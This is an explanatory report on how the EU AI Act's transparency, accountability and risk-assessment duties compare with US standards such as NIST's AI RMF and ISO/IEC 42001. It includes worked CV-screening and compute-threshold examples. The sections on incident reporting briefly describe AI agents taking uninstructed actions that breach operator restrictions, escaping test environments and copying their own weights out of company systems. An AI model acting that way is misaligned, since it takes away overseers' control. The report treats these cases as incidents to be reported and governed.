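# Transferring the EU AI Act's principles of transparency, accountability and risk assessment to US AI safety standards

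## What is being transferred, and who sets AI safety standards in the United States?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Like every EU regulation, it binds companies directly in all 27 member states. It covers firms that develop AI, sell it or use it in their work, including American firms whose products reach the European market. The United States has no federal law of this kind. For AI specifically, it has a few state laws, voluntary standards and official guidance, and a small federal testing centre.

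Three principles run through the Act. Transparency means telling users, customers and authorities what a system is and how it works. Accountability means that an identifiable company is answerable for the system and must keep records that an authority can check. Risk assessment means looking for the harm a system could do, before and after its release. Transferring these principles to the United States could mean several things, and which of them is feasible depends a good deal on who writes the rules in the EU and the US.

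### The Act in outline

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by risk. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, then added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the law as regulating systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

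The Act has different rules for systems and models. Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants, and the software runs on a language model that someone else trained. The ranking software is a system, and its use in hiring brings it under the rules for high-risk systems. The language model falls under the chapter on general-purpose models, which places the duties on the company that provides the model.

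The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers. *AI Act*, the European Commission's public overview of the law, begins with the nine practices the law bans, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The newest ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers AI that produces non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material.

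High-risk systems are the tier below the banned uses, and most of the Act's detailed duties apply to them. A system is high-risk if it forms part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a surgical robot, or if its use appears on a list annexed to the Act, which includes sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Before such a system goes on sale or into use, it needs a conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body checks that it meets the Act's requirements. The next tier covers systems that might mislead people about what they are seeing or talking to, such as image generators and chatbots, and the main duty is disclosure. The Act largely leaves alone the remaining systems, which pose little or no risk.

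General-purpose models have a separate, shorter set of tiers. Their providers have basic duties, chiefly documentation. Providers have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models.

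The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act for the first time in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the Act will not apply in full until August 2028.

### Laws, standards, guidance and tests

People use the phrase "AI safety standards" loosely, for at least four things that work differently.

A law binds everyone it covers, and a company that breaks it faces a penalty. A technical standard sets out rules or characteristics for repeated use, in a document that experts agree on and a recognised body approves. That is roughly the international definition, which *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) adopts. The plan comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Companies usually follow a standard by choice, because it is useful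 or customers ask for it, but a regulator can make it compulsory by writing it into a rule.

Official guidance comes from a public agency on its own authority. The main American example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), released in January 2023 to help organisations find and manage the risks of their AI systems. The framework is NIST's own voluntary guidance, though the agency consulted widely on it and many people call it a standard.

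A test produces a result about one system. In April 2026, for example, the federal testing centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Someone still has to decide which results are bad enough to delay a release. Without a law, the developer normally makes that decision.

Timing also matters, because a standard needs a reliable method behind it. NIST's 2024 plan warns that a standard written before the science is ready may be unhelpful or even technically incoherent. The topics NIST considered ready for standardisation included testing methods, transparency between companies about systems and data, and incident response plans. It thought test datasets and conformity assessment needed more scientific work first, and that techniques for explaining why a model produced a given output were even less ready.

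In Europe, a device called the harmonised standard joins law and technical standard. It works in steps:

1. The Act lays down a requirement in general terms. A high-risk system must, for instance, reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the Act gives no number.
2. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical detail.
3. The bodies draft and approve a standard, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
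4. A company that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity. Authorities start from the assumption that it meets the law, and anyone who disagrees has to show why.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, a law firm's online copy of the provision, shows that the presumption of conformity holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". Following a standard on quality management therefore doesn't create a presumption that a company's training data meets the Act's quality requirements. A company may also comply without using the standard, but it must then demonstrate its compliance itself.

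The harmonised standards are late. According to the European Parliament, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that date and a second one in August 2025, and the delay was one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. By October 2026 one standard had been published, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and the rest were still in preparation. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points providers of these models to the 2025 Code of Practice, which is voluntary and shows how they can meet their duties, but following the Code does not bring the presumption of conformity.

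An American body that wants to borrow from Europe can copy the text of the Act, which is complete. But much of the engineering detail a company would need to apply it does not exist yet, at least for high-risk systems.

### The American bodies

NIST is where most accounts of American AI standards begin. It is a non-regulatory agency, so it cannot order a developer to do anything, nor fine one that ignores its advice. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's topic page on AI, describes its role as research, testing and evaluation, developing guidelines and standards, and helping others apply good practice. (The page's odd title is recent, and the reason for it comes below.)

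Private organisations, such as engineering societies and industry associations, write most formal standards in the United States. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, coordinates them and accredits the organisations that write standards, but does not write standards itself. Federal officials take part in the drafting but don't run it. NIST's plan describes the federal government as "just one among many participants" in a system that the private sector leads. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 reinforces this arrangement by directing federal agencies to use private consensus standards instead of their own where practical.

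ANSI also represents the United States abroad. The main international forum for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Countries join through their national standards bodies, so American engineers take part through ANSI. The committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI work. European standards bodies can adopt the committee's texts as European standards, so it is one of the few places where Americans and Europeans already draft the same document.

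Binding rules come from elsewhere, including federal agencies with power over particular products. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards that manufacturers must meet (Associated Press story, ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). Its authority covers AI in cars, but no federal agency has a comparable mandate over AI models themselves. State legislatures have partly filled this gap with their own laws, which Congress could override (known as preemption).

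### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The federal testing centre has had three names in three years. NIST set it up as the US AI Safety Institute to continue work begun under President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

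The centre's emphasis changed when it was first renamed. In a March 2026 slide presentation, NIST (2026) listed its focus areas, without using the word "safety": the adoption of AI across the US economy, support for American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. The centre has continued to test for dangerous capabilities. Its own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, commits it to making voluntary agreements with developers, conducting unclassified evaluations of national security risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and helping industry develop voluntary standards.

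The agreements described on that page are voluntary, whereas the EU's AI Office supervises providers under a statute. The centre has the most relevant expertise of any federal office for adapting European rules, but it also has the diplomatic task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The page does not mention the EU, though the AI Act seems the most likely target.

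The newest name comes from the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". In the technology industry, superintelligence normally means a hypothetical intellect far beyond human ability. But the order defines SI as whatever already counts as artificial intelligence under an existing section of the US Code, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). That section covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, which would probably include a spam filter. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gives the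 president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

The change covers websites, reports, policy documents and correspondence, but not statutes, and agencies have applied it unevenly. Giella found that half of the 12 Office of Science projects in one Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" still had "AI" in their titles. NIST's risk framework is still called the AI RMF. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". "SI agent" in a federal document from October 2026 or later therefore means an AI agent, regardless of how capable it is.

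### Three meanings of transfer

Incident reporting, a small part of the Act, shows how differently a transfer can work. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

One kind of transfer copies the duty into binding law. Congress or a state legislature would require developers to report serious incidents to a public authority and penalize those that fail to. This is the fullest form of transfer, and it needs a majority in a legislature. Lawmakers can change the details, for example by choosing a different authority or deadline.

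Another kind of transfer puts the content of the duty into voluntary standards or guidance without making it mandatory. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which CAISSI wrote with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, comes close to this. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Three of them concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying government, and sharing information publicly. A developer that skips all three breaks no federal reporting rule. The document builds on NIST's own cybersecurity guidance and is not a copy of the EU rule, but the resemblance shows that American agencies can recommend much of what the EU requires without waiting for Congress.

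NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments from incident reporting, which it defines as a formal notification to a designated government body. Companies can exchange knowledge under purely private arrangements, but incident reporting needs an official recipient even when it is voluntary. More than 400 people took part in the workshop, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, lists updating the agency's general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents as a next step.

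The remaining kind of transfer is recognition, in which an authority on one side accepts compliance with the other side's system as sufficient, and neither side rewrites its rules. A developer that had reported an incident to the AI Office could satisfy an American authority by sending it the same report. Companies would find this the most attractive kind of transfer because it spares them double work. It is also the most demanding kind, because the two systems have to be similar enough for one report to serve both purposes.

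At present the two are not close, even on this small point. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" by loss of control. One occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's restrictions, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. An agent that escaped its test environment and did no damage would count under the American guidance but might well fall outside the European definition. The reverse would be true of a medical system that gave fatally wrong advice while staying within its permissions. The American guidance is also voluntary, and no American official certifies that a company has followed it, so a European authority has very little to recognise.

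## What do transparency, accountability and risk assessment require under the EU AI Act?

The Act's chapter on transparency contains only Article 50, and most of the duties that serve the three principles are elsewhere in the Act. A company's duties depend mainly on its role. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended law, contains the definitions of these roles. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. For example, a company that sells CV-screening software is a provider, and an employer that uses the software is a deployer.

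The Act covers companies that sell AI systems into the EU, as well as providers and deployers elsewhere if their system's output is intended for use in the EU. A recruitment agency in New York that uses AI to score candidates for a Dublin employer would probably fall under the Act even if it ran the software only in New York.

### Transparency

Most of what a provider must write about a high-risk system is not public. Article 11 requires the provider to finish technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date afterwards. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the system's purpose, the main design choices, the origin of the training data and the test results. The documentation is for authorities and outside assessors, and the provider must keep it for ten years. Small and medium-sized companies may fill in a simplified form instead. In the Digital Omnibus,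 the European Union extended that option to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the small-business category.

Under Article 12, the system must also automatically log events while it runs. Without these logs, nobody could find out months later what the system had done with a particular application. The provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The deployer must also receive instructions for use that state how accurate the system is and by what measure, when it becomes risky, how people should supervise it and, where appropriate, how well it performs on particular groups. An employer might learn from these instructions that a CV-screening tool is less reliable for applicants with foreign degrees.

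Under Article 49, before selling a system for one of the listed high-risk uses, the provider must register itself and the system in a mostly public EU database. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. If a provider concludes that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk rules, it must still register the system and document its reasoning. The Digital Omnibus shortened the entry for these systems.

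A deployer must tell people when a system for a listed use makes or helps make a decision about them. People seriously affected by such a decision have a right to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it (Article 86).

Article 50's disclosure rules, summarised in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, and must put machine-readable marks on generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, AI-generated texts on matters of public interest, and the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. But a chatbot needs no notice if it is obviously an AI, and a newspaper need not label an AI-written article that an editor has reviewed and takes responsibility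 for.

For general-purpose models, Article 53 requires four things of the provider:

- technical documentation, covering training, testing and evaluation results, which the AI Office can request;
- information for companies that build the model into their own systems, so that they understand its abilities and limits;
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs by which rightsholders forbid the mining of their works;
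- a public summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

Only the summary has to be public. Providers of open-source models need not supply the first two items, unless the model carries systemic risk.

### Accountability

The Act divides responsibility for a high-risk system between the provider, which designs it, and the organisation that uses it, with more of the obligations falling on the provider. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for design, testing, data handling, record-keeping and contact with authorities. These must specify the responsibilities of managers and staff. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact.

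Providers and deployers share responsibility for human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. It specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer would be unlikely to satisfy Article 26 if its recruiters could overrule the software in theory but had only twenty seconds per candidate and a manager who objected to exceptions.

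Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants therefore risks becoming a provider. The original provider must then help the new one. The Digital Omnibus specified that it must supply enough documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

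Providers must complete a conformity assessment before sale. For most listed uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system and documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking, the European product label. Biometric systems need an outside assessor, known as a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing procedure, with the Act's requirements added. A CV-screening tool can therefore be sold without outside examination, so whether this arrangement keeps providers honest depends largely on what happens after the first sale.

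The provider must collect evidence on how the system performs in use, following a plan in the technical documentation (Article 72). The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for such plans. If the provider finds that the system breaches the Act, the provider must correct, disable or withdraw it.

Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system is reasonably likely to be linked to the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights as well as physical harm, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring system can be reportable.

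National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, supervise most high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus assigned some to the AI Office, mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems inside very large online platforms or search engines. For these systems, AI Office officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until it complies.

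The fines have three ceilings, and for a large company the higher figure in each pair counts:

| Infringement | Fixed amount | Share of worldwide annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million | 7% |
| Most other duties | €15 million | 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million | 1% |

A provider that sells a high-risk system without a proper risk management system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000 for the same breach. The Digital Omnibus extended this concession to small mid-caps, except for banned practices.

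Article 101 caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It sets no lower cap for small firms.

### Risk assessment for high-risk systems

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Article 9 turns this into a cycle that the provider must run for as long as the system exists:

1. Identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended.
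2. Estimate and evaluate them, and do the same for foreseeable misuse.
3. Add risks that emerge from data collected after sale.
4. Take measures against them, then start again.

The provider should first design out risks as far as is technically feasible, then control those that remain, and only then rely on warnings and training for the deployer. It must test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance. The residual risk must be "acceptable". The Act does not quantify that term, so the harmonised standards, which are late, matter in practice.

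Under Article 9, the provider assesses the system's risks in general. The harm a system does can also depend on who uses it, so Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The deployer must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what specific harm they might suffer. It must also set out its arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then report the results to the market surveillance authority.

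According to CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights binds only public bodies, providers of public services, and banks and insurers that use AI for credit scoring or certain insurance decisions. CECU, a Spanish consumer federation, criticises the limited scope and the minimal procedural safeguards. Enforcement is also weaker than for neighbouring duties. The list of breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover includes Article 26 but not Article 27, so each member state largely decides the penalty for a missing assessment.

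The AI Office published a draft form for the fundamental rights impact assessment on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the form's questions follow the order of Article 27, and an explanatory notice covers who must fill it in and when. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. Once the form is final, deployers will have to use it. The Digital Omnibus spelled out that they may refer to the data protection impact assessment they have already written under EU privacy law instead of repeating it.

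### Worked example: a CV-screening system

Suppose a Texas company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its two European customers are a private retailer in Lyon and the city government there.

Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk because the Act lists filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk uses. The Act exempts systems that only perform narrow or preparatory tasks, which might cover a tool that only converts CVs to a common format. But the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by their personal data almost certainly counts as profiling.

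The vendor starts with the risk cycle. One foreseeable risk is that software trained on past hiring decisions reproduces the preferences of past managers. Suppose the test shows that it shortlists 30 of every 100 men but only 18 of every 100 women with comparable qualifications. The Act doesn't set a maximum gap, but the vendor must have chosen a threshold before the test and be able to defend it. To run the same comparison by ethnic origin, the vendor needs sensitive data that EU privacy law normally restricts. Article 4a, new in the Digital Omnibus, permits the vendor to use such data where synthetic or anonymised data will not do, if it protects the data strictly and deletes them once it has corrected the bias.

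After retraining the software and repeating the test, the vendor records the results in the technical documentation and describes the remaining weaknesses in the instructions for use. It does its own assessment of whether the software meets the Act's requirements, signs the declaration of conformity, registers the software and appoints an EU representative.

The retailer, as a deployer, assigns a trained recruiter who can overrule the software's ranking. It tells applicants that it uses the software and keeps the logs. It does not have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment, because it is a private employer and hiring is not a public service. The city government has the same duties, but must also write the assessment and register its use of the software. Applicants ranked by the same software therefore get different protection depending on who is hiring.

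If a rejected applicant shows that the software discriminated unlawfully, the employer must immediately inform the vendor, then the authority. The vendor must file its own report within 15 days.

### Which models carry systemic risk?

The Act's presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations treats training compute as a stand-in for capability. A common estimate of a model's training compute is

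training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters that its developer trains on 15 trillion tokens:

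6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is 3.6 times the threshold. The developer would have crossed it after about 4.2 trillion tokens, well before the end of training. With 70 billion parameters and the same data, the result is 6.3 × 10^24, and the presumption doesn't apply.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula counts only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active, comes to 3.6 × 10^24 on the same data, which is below the 10^25 threshold. The Act counts cumulative compute, which under its recitals (the explanatory preamble) includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The formula leaves these out, so a developer whose estimate is just under 10^25 could still be over the threshold.

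The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of business users. It can change the threshold too, which the Digital Omnibus left unchanged. Compute has the advantage that a developer can calculate it before training begins. But it is an indirect measure of capability, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model as training methods improve.

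Article 55 adds four duties to those of Article 53. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

### From identifying a risk to reporting it

Article 55 is less than a page long, and the details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which independent experts drafted and which binds only companies that sign it. The 400-billion-parameter model can again illustrate the procedure.

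The developer of a model with systemic risk needs a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it handles systemic risk across its models. The framework must be in force at least two weeks before release, and the developer must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must include the developer's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

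**Identifying the risks.** The Code requires the developer to consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The developer must also look for other risks, drawing on incidents and on experience with similar models. It then writes scenarios for each risk. For cyberattacks, one scenario might be that a criminal group uses the model to find a flaw in hospital software and shuts down several hospitals.

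To analyse the risks, the developer gathers outside information, such as incident databases and expert interviews, and tests the model itself. The tests may include experiments that compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Some testing must be open-ended, to catch unexpected behaviour. The developer uses this evidence to model how the harm could come about and to estimate its probability and severity. The estimates may be in numbers, as a percentage and a sum in euros, or in words, such as "unlikely" and "high".

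**Deciding whether the risks are acceptable.** For each of the four prescribed risks, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. One tier for cyberattacks might be breaking into a well-defended test network without human help. The developer must explain why staying below a given tier, or adding certain safeguards above it, keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss some of a model's capabilities and users can bypass safeguards.

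If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed with further development, internal use or release of the model. It must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment.

**Reporting.** The developer must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. It must also include the evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer may redact only what national security law requires, an exception that could matter to American companies. If the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it submits an interim version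 immediately. The developer must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

The AI Office does not license the model, and the developer does not have to wait for a reply. The Code does not say how much risk is too much. The developer sets the tiers, runs most of the tests and judges the result. One argument for this approach is that the methods are changing so quickly that a limit written into law in 2025 might by now measure the wrong thing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results for itself.

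The Code does contain some checks. A developer must give independent evaluators free access to its model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is demonstrably no riskier than one already assessed as safe. The developer normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. It must also divide responsibility for systemic risk inside the company into oversight, management, monitoring, and assurance to the board that the arrangements work. One recommended way to do this is to appoint a chief risk officer who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a legal reading and a detailed checklist for this division, which it treats as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification.

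Serious incidents have their own timetable, which starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement:

| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The five-day category expressly includes cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems. In this respect, the Code is closer than the Act's own definition to the American idea of a loss-of-control incident.

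The public sees much less of this than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove commercially sensitive information.

### When each duty applies

| Duty | Articles | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 5 | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the ban on AI-generated sexual abuse material |
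| Documentation, copyright policy and training summary for general-purpose models | 53 | 2 August 2025 |
| Systemic-risk duties | 55 | 2 August 2025 |
| Disclosure and labelling | 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems with a listed use, such as hiring | 9–17, 26, 27, 43, 49, 72, 73 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products (no registration or rights assessment) | 9–17, 26, 43, 72, 73 | 2 August 2028 |

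Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For newer models, the duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Its powers to demand information, gain access to models or order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Generators of synthetic content that were on sale before that date had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks.

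The Digital Omnibus postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set most of the duties, because standards and national authorities were not ready. The articles on conformity assessment, registration and incident reports are in other sections and formally took effect in August 2026, but they have nothing to apply to until the definition is in force. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates for incident reporting too.

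Machinery has left the main regime altogether. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply to them are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so the Texas vendor could sell its first licence in November 2027 and keep selling the unchanged software to private employers for years. For software meant for public authorities, such as the Lyon city government's, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

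## How much of this do US standards already contain?

Suppose the Texas company that sells CV-screening software had no European customers. No federal AI law would oblige it to assess risks or keep records, but it could voluntarily follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI. If it followed both conscientiously, it would do most of the risk assessment and paperwork that the Act requires, though no authority would oblige it to.

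### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST wrote the AI RMF for organisations of any size in any sector. The four functions at its core are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) explains that Govern applies to all of an organisation's risk management, while Map, Measure and Manage can apply to a single system. An online guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, counts 72 subcategories within the functions. Each describes a result to aim for and leaves the method open.

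For the Texas vendor, Govern would mean keeping an inventory of its AI systems, training its staff and making clear who handles which risk. Its executives would take responsibility for decisions about risk. Under Map, the vendor would write down what the software is for, who will use it, whom it could harm and how much risk the vendor will tolerate. It would also estimate how likely and how large each effect is. Measure covers testing, including for reliability, security and bias, and the vendor should note any risk it cannot measure. Under Manage, it would decide whether to go ahead, rank the risks by priority, and choose whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept the serious ones. It would then document the remaining risk to buyers and users.

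This is close to the cycle in Article 9 of the Act. Neither the EU nor NIST puts a number on acceptable risk, so companies set their own thresholds. But a European authority can later find a company's threshold too lax and demand changes, while NIST doesn't review these thresholds and has no power to overrule them.

NIST's original framework says little about general-purpose models. Drum's *EU: Navigating the AI Act*, a lawyer's comparison written around the Act's adoption in 2024, found that only the Act addressed them directly. NIST partly filled that gap in July 2024 with its Generative AI Profile, a companion document on twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. According to Dhiman's *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the profile suggests more than 200 actions, each linked to one of the framework's four functions.

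The twelve risks only partly match the four that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers of the most capable models to consider. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have their own entry in the Profile. Cyberattacks fit under information security, and manipulation fits loosely under information integrity. Loss of control over a model has no entry, although NIST and its partner agencies have since covered it in their 2026 guidance on incidents. Other entries cover more everyday problems, such as confabulation (a model stating falsehoods with confidence), privacy and intellectual property. The Profile is more useful to a bank introducing a chatbot than to a laboratory deciding whether its next model is too dangerous to release.

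### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work. It follows the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, in which the organisation plans its controls, operates them, checks whether they work and corrects them. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The standard shares its structure with ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used information security standard, so a company already certified to ISO/IEC 27001 can extend its existing management system to AI.

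A company can be certified under the standard, but it can only declare that it follows the AI RMF. An accredited outside body audits the company and, if satisfied, issues a certificate that typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment where a system could seriously affect individuals, groups or society. This requirement can apply where the Act's does not. The private retailer in Lyon doesn't have to write the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, but if it sought ISO/IEC 42001 certification covering that software, it would probably have to assess the effect on applicants.

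### The comparison, duty by duty

Drum found that the Act and the AI RMF define risk the same way and that both rely on risk assessment, testing and documentation. The table compares the Act's duties for high-risk systems with two documents used in the US, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. The AI RMF entries and most of the ISO/IEC 42001 entries follow Microsoft's clause-by-clause comparison, which NIST hosts and which used the final draft of the ISO standard.

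| EU duty | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transparency** | | | |
| Technical documentation and instructions for deployers | Document tests, limits and human oversight | Technical documentation, information for users | Match |
| Event logs, kept at least six months | Monitor the system in use | Record event logs | Weaker: no minimum period |
| Informing affected people and explaining decisions | Let users and affected communities report problems and appeal | Information for interested parties | Weaker: no legal right |
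| Entry in an EU database | None | None | Absent |
| **Accountability** | | | |
| Quality management, defined responsibilities | Clear roles, executives responsible for risk decisions | The core of the standard | Match |
| Human oversight | Define, assess and document it | Processes for responsible design and use | Match in aim |
| Separate legal duties for provider and deployer, with fines | One broad term, "AI actors"; no penalties | Roles; pressure from customers and contracts | Absent |
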